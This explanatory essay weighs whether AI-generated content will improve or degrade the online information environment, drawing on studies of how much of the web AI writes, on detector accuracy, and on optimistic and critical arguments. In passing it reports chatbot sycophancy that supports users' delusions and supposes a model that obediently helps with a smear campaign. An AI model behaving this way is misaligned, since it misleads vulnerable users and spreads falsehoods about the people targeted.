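# Will AI-generated content degrade or improve the online information environment?

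## What counts as AI content, and how much of it there is

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video produced entirely or mostly by a generative model. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write articles, product pages and comments, and related models make pictures and short films. Less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, machine-written text makes up a substantial part of the web.

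People disagree about how AI-generated content will affect the information environment, meaning what people encounter online and their ability to judge it and add to it. Some expect an improvement, because today's platforms carry a good deal of human-made falsehood and abuse, and a reasonably well-behaved AI system might produce less of both. Others expect degradation and point to "AI slop", critics' term for material mass-produced mainly to win views. Still others worry that people could lose influence over culture and public debate even if the AI content were pleasant and true. All these predictions depend partly on how much AI content there is and where people come across it.

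Counting AI content requires distinguishing AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, which a person made and a model edited or partly wrote. A roofer who asks a chatbot for 600 words on gutters and pastes the answer onto his website has published AI-generated text. If a nurse writes about her own ward and has a chatbot fix the grammar, the result is AI-assisted. Plenty of writing falls between these two cases, and researchers draw the line in different places.

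The definition of AI-generated content applies whether a person or an AI agent posts it. An AI agent is a model that operates software without a person approving each step. People probably post most of the AI-generated text on the web, but an agent can run a blog or a social media account by itself. The estimates below include both cases because the tools behind them analyze only the text and cannot determine whether a person or an automated account posted it.

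Finally, the AI share can be measured in three ways. The stock is the AI share of everything that exists online, the flow is the AI share of what people and machines newly publish, and exposure is the AI share of what people view. These can differ widely. If models wrote every page published next month, the flow would be 100% but the stock would hardly change, and exposure would not change if nobody opened those pages.

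### How a text detector works

A text detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Developers build detectors in two main ways. One is to train a neural network on many passages labelled as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated until it predicts the label well, which is how the detection company Pangram built its open model. The other needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and machine-written text tends to use the more probable ones. Binoculars, an open tool of this type, measures how improbable a passage is according to one language model and divides that by how improbable a second model's predictions are according to the first. The division adjusts for subjects on which any text would look improbable.

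A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it does not flag. A detector with a sensitivity of 50% misses half of the AI-written texts, and one with a specificity of 99% wrongly flags one human-written text in a hundred. Setting a stricter cut-off score for flagging texts raises specificity but lowers sensitivity.

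Both numbers also vary with the type of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested several detectors on texts of known origin. Pangram's open model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts, and Binoculars caught 73%. On texts that people had written together with a model, Pangram's open model flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Pangram's model caught only 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages. The choice of detector therefore determines how much AI-assisted text is counted.

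Because of these errors, the share of pages that a detector flags differs from the share that AI wrote. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that statisticians also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

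A hypothetical detector flags 10% of pages. It catches 50% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones (a specificity of 99%). The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 18%. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote about 184. The detector catches 92 of these and wrongly flags 8 of the other 816, for a total of 100 flags. The raw figure of 10% is too low because the detector misses far more AI-written pages than it wrongly flags human-written ones. When AI text is very rare, the raw figure is too high, and nearly every flag is a false alarm.

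### Two estimates from the same archive

Much of the research starts from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that captures a large sample of the public web about once a month and archives it openly. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored the text with Pangram's open model, from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. These pages made up 10% of the July 2026 crawl, compared with about 1% of the crawls from before ChatGPT, most of which were presumably false positives. The share in 2026 was around 9% on .com domains, 4.6% on .org domains and about 1% on .edu and .gov domains.

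Word counts, which don't depend on AI detectors, also support the upward trend. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and words that models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "testament", had become more than twice as frequent. People picking up chatbots' habits could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

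The 10% figure covers existing pages, many of which are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Pew Research Center, which did the analysis, compares this with the 35% that Jonas Dolezal and colleagues found among newly published websites using another method. However, only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl have a date in their code, and they are not a random subset, because news sites and blogs tend to date their posts while a plumber's home page usually has no date.

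Visokay and colleagues used the same archive one month later and estimate that 23.6% of eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, more than twice Pew's overall figure. Their sample covers 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains, from 71 crawls since January 2019. They find that growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

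Their sample was designed to show where on the web AI text appears. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of links to a domain and the importance of the linking domains, and divided them into six groups. In the most central group, some 900 domains that include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, which makes up nine-tenths of all domains, the share was 27.5%. The web's periphery consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a Louisville dog-walking service or a German hair salon. The two least central groups account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021, although they also hold about 70% of the pages.

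Language doesn't explain why the two teams' estimates differ so much, because the gap is wider for English pages alone. Bestvater and colleagues looked only at English pages and put the share at 10%. Visokay and colleagues included every language, which lowered their average. They put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

A good part of that gap comes from what counts as a page. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, then kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which were 58% of captured pages across the archive. This filter excludes log-in screens and bare lists of links, few of which would have contained any prose for a model to write. Pew Research Center used the body text of each sampled page as Common Crawl supplies it. Visokay and colleagues say their detector would flag roughly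 13% to 19% of English pages if they kept every capture and skipped the clean-up. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. Something else must therefore also contribute to the gap.

Weighting probably explains little of the difference between the two estimates, because both are designed to estimate the same average over pages. Pew's random sample gives every page the same chance of selection. Visokay and colleagues took extra pages from the most central domains, because a plain random sample would contain too few of them, and then weighted each group by its actual number of pages.

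Correction for detector error matters more. The 10% is the raw share of pages flagged, while the 23.6% comes from a statistical model that makes the same correction as the formula above and estimates the detectors' error rates at the same time. The model estimates specificity by treating nearly all flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, and sensitivity from test collections of known AI text. It allows both rates to change once after 2021. The two teams also seem to have run the detector at different settings, or on differently cleaned text, because Pangram's open model flagged 4.5% of the older English-only pages in the larger sample and only about 1% of those in Pew's.

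The larger study has the better design, but its estimate is less precise than its 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. Most variations of its model stay close to that interval. However, a pilot that allowed the detectors' specificity to keep drifting after 2021 gave a final share between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift was permitted. Flags can rise because there is more AI text or because the detector has become worse at recognising human text, and unlabelled web pages don't provide a way to tell which. The second detector, Binoculars, helps little, since in the latest crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram's open model had flagged. A quarter of all pages with a reasonable amount of text is a fair but rough working figure for the AI share.

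### New articles and whole websites

Estimates for newly published content are higher. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published by the marketing agency Graphite in May 2026, covers 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It estimates that AI wrote most of the text in 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's launch and in 48% within two years. The share then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

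Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and tested each of them. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and, on average, missed fewer than 2% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for errors that small changes almost nothing when the estimated share is near one half. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked, and the detectors may do much worse on those.

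The selection of articles affects the result more than the detectors do. The sample included only pages with a date, at least 100 words and code identifying them to search engines as articles. Publishers who add such code generally want search traffic, and they have the strongest reason to mass-produce cheap articles. Finding that half of these pages are AI-generated is therefore weak evidence of the share among government notices, forum threads or shop pages.

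*AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) cites a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. None of the text measurements comes near that. Graphite suggests that the share of AI articles plateaued because publishers saw them doing badly in search and held back, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

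The AI share of everything online can grow while the AI share of new articles stays flat at half, as long as AI wrote much less than half of what already exists. That does not by itself explain why the overall share has been growing faster since early 2025. The total volume of publishing may have increased, or small businesses may be having models rewrite their old service pages, which a sample of dated articles would miss. Some of the acceleration may also be detector drift.

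*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and two colleagues, 2026) estimates volume by counting whole websites whose informational prose is mostly machine-written. It takes 15 pages from each site, runs the detector Binoculars on every page and feeds the spread of scores to a simple classifier. A detector that errs on single pages can still be right about a site, because with enough pages its correct results outnumber its mistakes. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. It flagged almost none of the sites where a model had only polished human text.

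In He and Govindan's data, 2.0% of the sites that first appear in the second half of 2022 were mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for January to July 2026. The drop is probably not real, because their method detected none of the test sites they generated with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. They therefore present their figures as lower bounds. Pangram's commercial detector identified the new sites they had made with the website builder Wix, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, against about $300 for Binoculars. Binoculars' failure to detect text from these models may also partly explain why its results so rarely matched those of Pangram's open model in the page-level study.

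Many of these sites exist to earn money from passing visitors. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of the machine-written sites and 59.9% of the others. Links for subscriptions or donations, which depend on readers coming back, appeared on 3.1% of the machine-written sites and 8.6% of the others. A fairly small number of owners can add a great deal to both the stock and the flow of AI content. One group of 18 sites shared a single advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Among sites that predate ChatGPT and turned up in search results, those now dominated by machine text had typically more than doubled their output of new pages since its release, while the others had slowed down.

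The headline figures refer to quite different things:

| Study | What the authors counted | Stock or flow | Does AI-edited text count? | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Stock | If the editing is substantial | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | Stock of recent pages | If the editing is substantial | 35% |
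| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Stock | Yes | 23.6% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Flow | If AI text outweighs human text | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites first seen in January to July 2026 | Flow of sites | No | At least 20.9% |

### Pages and views

None of the figures in the table measures how often people see AI content. A recipe that nobody has opened counts as much as the front page of a national newspaper.

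One crude way to adjust for this is to weight domains by PageRank, which can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each domain. The 900 or so most central domains hold about 4% of the pages in the archive but 30% of the PageRank, and they have the lowest share of AI text. A rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' figures for each group of domains suggests that weighting by PageRank would lower the August 2026 share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. However, real people don't click links at random, and they arrive from search engines, apps and messages from friends.

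Search results are closer to what people see. He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one such site appeared in the top ten results. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 against 11. In a separate study, summarised in The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google Search and 82% of those in ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that AI articles tended to rank lower. The ranking results differ, perhaps because the studies used different search engines and questions. In both studies, the AI share of search results is far below the one half that Graphite reports for new articles.

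Search results do not show which pages people visit, and much of what people look at never enters Common Crawl. The archive misses pages behind log-ins, content inside apps and most of the large social media platforms. The 500-character minimum excludes individual posts, comments and reviews, where much online argument takes place, and text detectors cannot identify AI-generated video. Someone who spends the evening on a short-video app and in a few group chats may not open any page of the kind these researchers counted. To measure exposure properly, they would need records of what people open and how long they stay, and the platforms hold most of those records.

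## The case that AI content makes the internet more truthful and kinder

Some people see AI's growing share of the internet as good news. No77e, a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI, argued in a short post that today's internet is full of bullying and lies, and that AI systems have so far been more truthful and kinder than people. No77e concluded that a much larger AI population would make the internet a much better experience for humans, as long as the AI systems are adequately aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers and users intend and avoid serious harm.

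This case compares AI content with what people already post online. Under most posts, the alternative to an AI-written comment is one from another stranger, which may be an insult or a made-up statistic. An AI system can make a fair number of mistakes and still do better than that, even if readers would usually prefer a careful paragraph by an expert. The same is largely true of entertainment. In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw recalls what people watched before generative AI: a mechanised voice reading out a Reddit story while somebody plays the mobile game Subway Surfers, or a quick narration of an old film in 12 parts. Replacing one of these with an AI-generated clip hardly lowers the standard.

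No77e grants that everything depends on alignment. An internet full of misaligned AI would be bad for people, but No77e thinks the reason would be human disempowerment (people losing influence over their own future) rather than any of the usual complaints about AI content. No77e overlooks a middle case, in which a model faithfully follows the instructions of a user who wants a smear campaign, so "adequate" alignment has to include refusing such requests.

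The choice of model also matters. In an earlier comment on a story about an AI takeover (listed on LessWrong under *All of No77e's Comments + Replies*), the same user suggested that events might still turn out well if near-future systems were basically as aligned as the best ones at the time. But someone who mass-produces cheap articles has no particular reason to choose the best-behaved model.

### What No77e saw on Instagram and TikTok

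In a later update, No77e reported feeling good about the prediction so far. Instagram and TikTok carried a significant amount of AI-generated video, but it had not overrun either platform. Most of what No77e had seen was low-brow animated stories, fantasy or science-fiction scenes set to music, colourful art, and cute animals. The videos' worst fault was low quality, which No77e considered minor. They rarely contained the bullying, meanness or lies often found in other content, so No77e rated AI slop as better than the average post.

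No77e also changed the explanation. No77e had originally predicted a kinder internet because of the character of AI systems, but the update gave most of the credit to the people making the videos, who seemed to be using the tools with good intentions, and to guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or soften harmful requests. This makes the good result less secure, because people with worse intentions could take up the same tools, or a company could loosen its filters, and the videos would get nastier even if the underlying models had not changed.

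One clear harm in the update is that a significant category of AI video is passed off as real. No77e had seen many comment sections where people argued over whether a clip was genuine, and thought that this could erode trust and was generally negative.

All of this is one person's impression of two apps. No77e gave no counts, and both apps choose videos for each user, so somebody who lingers on cartoon animals will see more of them. In an earlier argument about AI-written posts on LessWrong, No77e had pointed out that people may already have read and liked plenty of AI text, because they recognise it only when they dislike it. For example, one reader of Venkatesh Rao's newsletter, which Rao describes as "unabashedly slop-positive", wondered why he disagreed with an essay so much more than usual, then found out that a model had written it. This bias makes AI text look worse than it is, but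 it can make AI video look better than it is, because viewers mistake the most convincing fakes for real footage. Audits that sample and label short videos are a better guide than a user's memory of a feed.

### The objection about elections

One reader called the update anecdotal and said that people had used generative AI to subvert elections in Romania, where this led to an annulment, and to some extent in New York City. A 2024 OpenAI report had described influence operations that used the company's models, and openly available models had become far more capable in the 18 months since. The reader concluded that malicious operators were probably producing a significant amount of online content, and that much of it would be too good to look like slop.

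A reply in the thread disputed the Romanian example. Its writer said that, as far as they knew, generative AI was not the reason for the annulment, though the broader point stood.

That answer fits the OECD's *AI-driven social media interference annuls Romania presidential vote* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after reports that over 25,000 accounts and bot-driven advertisements had gathered 179 million impressions in favour of a pro-Russian fringe candidate. But the "AI" in the entry consists of bot accounts and automated or algorithmic advertising, which can promote a video that a person filmed on a phone without any use of a generative model. The entry isn't a strong source, since its summary is labelled as AI-generated, but it doesn't support the claim that AI-made content decided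 the outcome.

*Don't panic yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI in the 2024 elections, also concludes that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is stronger evidence against the fear that AI would swing elections than for No77e's view, because a false post that changes nobody's vote still makes a feed less truthful.

So a weaker form of the reader's broader point still holds. Covert campaigns that use good models could be common, and one person browsing Instagram would not detect them. But knowing what a model can produce doesn't help us much in estimating how much of it people publish. On websites, at least, money seems to be a more common motive, as He and Govindan's findings on advertising suggest.

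### Chatbots and a shared picture of the facts

Several commentators have drawn similar conclusions from chatbots. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that push people's views of reality apart, such as the printing press and social media, from media that pull them together, such as American network television between the 1950s and the 1990s. He argues that large language models belong to the second group. A social media feed shows each user what that person finds engaging or infuriating, whereas a chatbot that knows little about its user behaves in basically the same way for everyone.

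His main example is an argument on X about the death of Renee Good, whom an officer from the US immigration agency ICE shot in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform, whether the video showed Good trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that it did not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports similar answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, and attributes the agreement to companies training them on very similar text.

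The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* gives another reason to expect the shared picture to be fairly accurate. Newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals make up a much larger share of the training data than of the internet, and developers then train the models to follow mainstream expert opinion. Chatbots' errors therefore tend to favour conventional opinion over fringe views. X users ask Grok to check claims thousands of times a day. On one day in May 2026, it confirmed that heating and cooling firms mark up refrigerant by 1,000% to 2,000% and rejected a story that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were planning to eliminate livestock by 2030.

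The philosopher Dan Williams made the most sweeping version of this case in an openly speculative March 2026 essay. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, he contrasts platforms that reward division and negativity with models that companies build to give accurate, balanced answers. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) draws on Williams's point that giving everyone a voice has not helped people hear better. Online choice has produced excellent information for the small minority who look for it, but it has also given Candace Owens and Andrew Tate a large audience.

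The economics writer Noah Smith is also gloomy about how people debate online without AI. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he says outsiders who break into public debate through aggression and attention-seeking have gone too far, and he cites an audit in which Twitter's ranking system amplified hostile posts.

Some data supports the claim about moderation. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and political beliefs to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. A reply in UnHerd called the analysis questionable at best and disputed his placing Grok on the centre-right. Brady and Finkel, who have spent years researching what polarises Americans, reject the optimistic forecast altogether in *Social media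 polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. Even if Burn-Murdoch's result holds, it doesn't show that chatbots make people's beliefs more accurate, because a moderate position can be mistaken.

The view's supporters largely accept this. Matthews recalls that CBS dismissed the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Network news gave Americans a common picture, but it was limited and slanted. The Argument likewise concedes that a shared reality need not be true. Matthews also worries about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which in bad cases has meant supporting a person's delusions. He suspects that it affects a minority of users after very long conversations, but he isn't sure.

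A more serious difficulty is that these writers mostly discuss people who ask a chatbot a question. Other people do read some of the answers, such as Grok's replies on X or the summaries at the top of Google's results. But most AI-generated articles and videos in feeds are there because somebody told a model what to produce and then published it, and that person may want clicks or converts more than accuracy. The Argument acknowledges in a footnote that a model will supply the strongest possible case for or against any position, true or not. Good answers to sincere questions are therefore only indirect evidence about the AI content in feeds.

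### The argument as an average

A little arithmetic shows what the hopeful view needs. Suppose that every item online has a quality score from 0 to 1 that reflects how truthful and kind it is. Let H be the average score of human-made content, A the average score of AI-generated content and s the AI share. Then:

average quality = (1 − s)H + sA

The same expression can be written as H + s(A − H). If A is greater than H and H stays fixed, the average rises steadily as s, the AI share, grows. For No77e's argument, s should measure the AI share of what people see.

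Suppose, as an invented example, that human content scores 0.60, AI content scores 0.70, and AI accounts for 30% of views. The average is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63, which is 0.03 higher than on an internet without AI. If the arrival of AI content also lowers the human score to 0.55, the average becomes 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.595, slightly below where it started, even though AI content is better than human content throughout. The gain disappears once the human score falls to about 0.557. A small effect on human content can cancel a much larger advantage in AI content because human content still makes up most of what people see.

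The disagreement is then about whether A exceeds H, whether H stays fixed as s grows, and whether average quality is the right measure.

Whether A exceeds H depends on which posts ranking systems show people, so comparing a typical person with a typical chatbot isn't enough. If the audit that Smith cites is right, Twitter's system favoured hostility, which lowers H as viewers experience it. But AI content passes through the same ranking, and its makers can produce a hundred versions and keep whichever one spreads. If platforms go on rewarding outrage, A could fall towards H or below it without any change in the models.

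H could move in either direction. People who know that Grok may check their claims might post fewer false ones. But AI answers can take readers away from the people who write the material those answers are based on. The Argument cites a Pew Research Center study of searches in March 2025, which found that users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared. Writers who lose their readers may stop writing, and careful writers may stop before others do.

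The choice of measure is the hardest of these to settle with data. A single score has to combine truthfulness with kindness, and neither is a good measure of craft. *in defense of slop*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that whenever something gets cheaper to make, people make much more of it and average quality "necessarily falls". The essay's examples are failures of craft, such as unedited tweets and AI illustrations with the wrong number of fingers. Its argument need not contradict No77e, because a clumsy picture of a cat can lower the average for craft while raising the average for kindness.

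The same essay nevertheless expects a golden age of creativity, because cheap tools allow more experiments and a thoughtful reader with good search tools can find the good results and ignore the rest. On that view, the best material a reader can find matters more than the average. A commenter objected that attention doesn't work this way, citing a YouTube channel that published around ten AI-generated *Simpsons* recaps a day, many of them about Elon Musk visiting Springfield. Nearly all of the thousand or so videos failed, but an occasional one drew hundreds of thousands of views, which was enough to make producing them all worthwhile. Better filters would help people who use them, but most viewers watch what appears in their feed.

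Averages also hide rare but serious harms. If 980 of every 1,000 AI videos are harmless and score 0.71, while the other 20 are convincing fakes that score 0, A is still about 0.70. In this calculation, a few dozen harmless videos can outweigh a fake recording of a politician on the eve of a vote. And with A at 0.70 and H at 0.60, the average is highest when s reaches 1 and nobody sees anything a person made. Someone who thinks people should have a part in making their own culture will want a measure that counts this as a loss.

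## The case that AI content degrades the internet

Critics of AI content mainly worry that human-made content will get worse as the AI share grows, so that H in the average above falls as s rises. They argue that large amounts of easily produced material, even if most of it is harmless, make careful work harder to find and less worth doing.

### What people mean by slop

Users of anonymous forums such as 4chan were already calling lazily made films "slop" in the 2010s, and people began applying the word to AI images once tools like Midjourney appeared. To find out what people now mean by it, Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, collected 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six forums between January 2023 and October 2025. Li sorted them by theme and Banks reviewed the result. They define AI slop as AI-generated content that has basic flaws,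 spreads because platforms reward it, and causes arguments among its audience.

Visual faults in AI content, such as fused bodies or an exit sign reading "expror", came up in 108 posts and comments, and cruelty or other immoral scenes came up in 92. Incoherent plots came up in 63 and falsehoods in only 39. In 35, people objected to the content because a machine had made it, regardless of how it looked.

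Low quality and harm are separate problems. A clumsy cat picture hurts nobody, but a polished advert for a fake cure is dangerous because it is well made. One Reddit user said that their parents had given up prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated adverts. Better models will fix the clumsy pictures but could also make such adverts more convincing.

The counts show which faults people complain about, not how common each fault is, because people who post in r/aifails are looking for failures. Still, the many complaints about animal abuse and bigotry fit poorly with No77e's impression that AI videos are rarely mean.

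In 68 of the posts and comments, people said they enjoyed AI videos, and some refused to call the ones they liked slop. Li and Banks cite Kommers and colleagues, who argue that slop meets a demand for very specific, personalised content that people can't or won't make enough of. The Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) likewise suggests that slop may partly reflect a mismatch between what audiences want and what human creators supply.

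### Cheap production and crowded feeds

Before generative models, a long article with tidy references showed at least that somebody had spent hours on it. The effort required deterred people who didn't care, though it didn't guarantee that the article was right. Li and Banks point out that text can now have the visual signs of human labour without anyone having done the work, so readers have lost a rough but useful filter.

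In Live Science's *It won’t be so much a ghost town as a zombie apocalypse*, Adam Nemeroff, who works on teaching technology at Quinnipiac University, says the magazine *Clarkesworld* had to stop taking submissions because so many people were sending in AI-generated writing. Submitting a story had come to take almost no effort, but editors still needed as long as before to read one.

Shoppers and readers face the same problem without an editor's training. A post on the sceptics' site The NESS (2026) describes how hard it has become to find real artwork on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods. The author expects most people to tire of sorting and either leave the site or stop caring whether a picture is AI-generated. But how much the volume of AI content crowds out better work depends on the ranking system. Graphite's results suggest that search engines hold back a good deal of AI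 text, but some of the Reddit users had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times and still got AI videos in their feeds.

Another worry is that fluent writing hides mistakes. Careless human writing often has visible flaws, such as bad spelling or a muddled argument, but a model's prose is equally smooth when it is wrong. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a research survey, warns that false text can reach people as fluent answers that resemble knowledge. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes company filings in which the hotel group Hilton and the security company Fortinet warn that AI may produce content that appears correct but is inaccurate. These warnings are legal precautions and don't measure how often such errors occur.

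This argument can hold even if AI text contains fewer errors than human text. Suppose a human article has ten errors and readers notice six, leaving four unnoticed. An AI article with six errors does more damage if readers notice just one, because five go unnoticed.

Critics also expect AI content to narrow the range of ideas. Madsen and Puyt, whom Li and Banks quote, describe slop as a flood of "lazy, derivative, endlessly recycled" content. Reddit users complained of seeing the same cat in slightly different plots. The similarity that Matthews welcomed in chatbots' answers is a drawback in fiction, art or political ideas, where people benefit from having many different attempts to choose from.

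### A market for lemons

When fakes are common, people may also start to distrust what is real. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power*, named after the machines that pass as human in *Battlestar Galactica*, argues that people who can never be sure whether something is real become suspicious of everything and dismiss genuine content as fake. Nemeroff advises readers to assume that content is AI-generated and look for evidence that it isn't. That may be sensible for each reader, but it harms honest writers. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI video clips disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones.

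The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in 1970. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", a bad car, but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Without those cars, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers lower their offers and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too. *AI-generated lemons* applies the idea to AI-generated text in scientific journals and on social media. The designer Frank Chimero calls search results and social media feeds lemon markets.

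In an invented example of how this could work, readers know a website's average quality but can't judge an article before opening it, so every article earns the same amount, $1 per point of average quality. The site starts with 100 articles of each of the first three types below, then somebody adds 100 AI articles.

| Type of article | Quality | Cost of making one |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 100 | $70 |
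| Explainer | 80 | $50 |
| Quick rewrite of other news | 40 | $25 |
| AI article | 20 | $1 |

Before the AI articles arrive, average quality is (100 + 80 + 40) / 3, or about 73. Each article earns about $73, and all the writers cover their costs. The AI articles lower the average to 60, which doesn't cover the cost of a $70 investigation, so the investigators leave. The average then falls to (80 + 40 + 20) / 3, or about 47, and the writers of explainers, which cost $50 each, leave too. Only rewrites and AI articles remain, with an average of 30. Readers have lost investigations that were worth $100 to them and cost only $70 to make. If there were more than 300 AI articles, the average would drop below 25 and the rewrites would disappear as well.

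The outcome depends on how good the AI articles are. If their quality is 60 or more, average quality would stay at 70 or above and nobody would leave. But this assumes that every new article finds its own readers. If 400 articles share the attention that 300 used to get, each earns three-quarters as much. AI articles with a quality of 80, which is better than the human average, would then raise average quality to 75 but cut earnings to about $56 per article. The investigators would leave, and average quality would settle at about 67, lower than before the AI articles arrived.

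The original spiral assumes that readers can't tell good articles from bad ones, even after many visits, and that an article's earnings follow the average quality. It also assumes that better work costs more to produce and that writers stop when it doesn't pay. These assumptions are only partly true online. The anonymous blog *just a tourist* notes that some readers, especially experts, recognise AI text at least sometimes, and plenty of people write for pleasure.

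When authors have a reputation, their articles' earnings no longer depend on the average quality of the site. If readers recognise the investigators by name and expect a quality of 100, an investigation earns $100, or $75 when attention is shared among 400 articles, which still covers its cost. Subscriptions work similarly because readers pay for an outlet they already trust and can cancel if it gets worse. Identifiable authors also risk losing readers' trust when they publish rubbish.

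*AI-generated lemons* therefore recommends a credible signal of who the author is. A byline alone isn't enough, since He and Govindan found 18 sites that used the same invented author. Proof that a person wrote something doesn't make it good, but it lets readers remember who wrote it. All these remedies favour people who already have a following, while a newcomer has to get through a period when readers treat her work as average.

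Labelling AI content is a less reliable remedy. In the economic model of *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a disclosure rule discourages AI work, which raises overall quality when that work is poor and lowers it when that work is good. The timing of labels may also matter. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) concludes that good content lasts only if audiences can still recognise it and it is still worthwhile to make, and that audiences should get help recognising it before quality declines. Neither result was measured on real platforms.

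### When writers lose their readers

Writers can also lose their income because readers get what they need from an AI system. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that if AI companies can freely use human work to make substitutes, people will have much less reason to invest in good work. The paper's model also produces an "originality penalty", in which original work doesn't earn the premium that its scarcity would normally bring.

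Nell Watson, an AI ethics engineer who also spoke to Live Science, describes how this could happen on the web. People who have AI agents read a website for them never see its adverts, so the publisher puts up a paywall, blocks the agents or eventually closes. Each closure removes a source that the AI systems relied on. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a model in which a creator's exit lowers the quality of the AI trained on her work. The obvious remedy, paying her for the data, can still increase displacement, presumably because more training data makes the AI a better substitute for her.

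This dependence may also limit the damage. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) argues that AI can't replace people completely, because it can't perceive everything they can and needs their first-hand accounts. For example, somebody has to attend a council meeting before a model can summarise it. But the argument only rules out complete replacement, so a town could still go from five reporters to one.

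### The dead internet theory

The most extreme version of the critics' case is older than ChatGPT. In January 2021, a user called IlluminatiPirate started a thread on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, claiming that most of the internet was fake and accusing the US government of using AI to deceive the whole world. According to the theory, as Futurism's *Bots on Bots* describes it, the internet's "death" came in 2016 or 2017, and most of the apparent people online are bots.

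*The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021) brought the theory to a wider audience. Tiffany described Twitter accounts that posted nearly identical messages beginning "i hate texting" and received tens of thousands of likes.

Most people who use the phrase "dead internet" today leave out the conspiracy. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’* that Ohanian blames bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop", which could include dull posts by real people. Hal Berghel, a computer scientist at UNLV, defended the core of the theory in January 2026, citing the Pravda network, which spreads fake news and plants text for language models to pick up.

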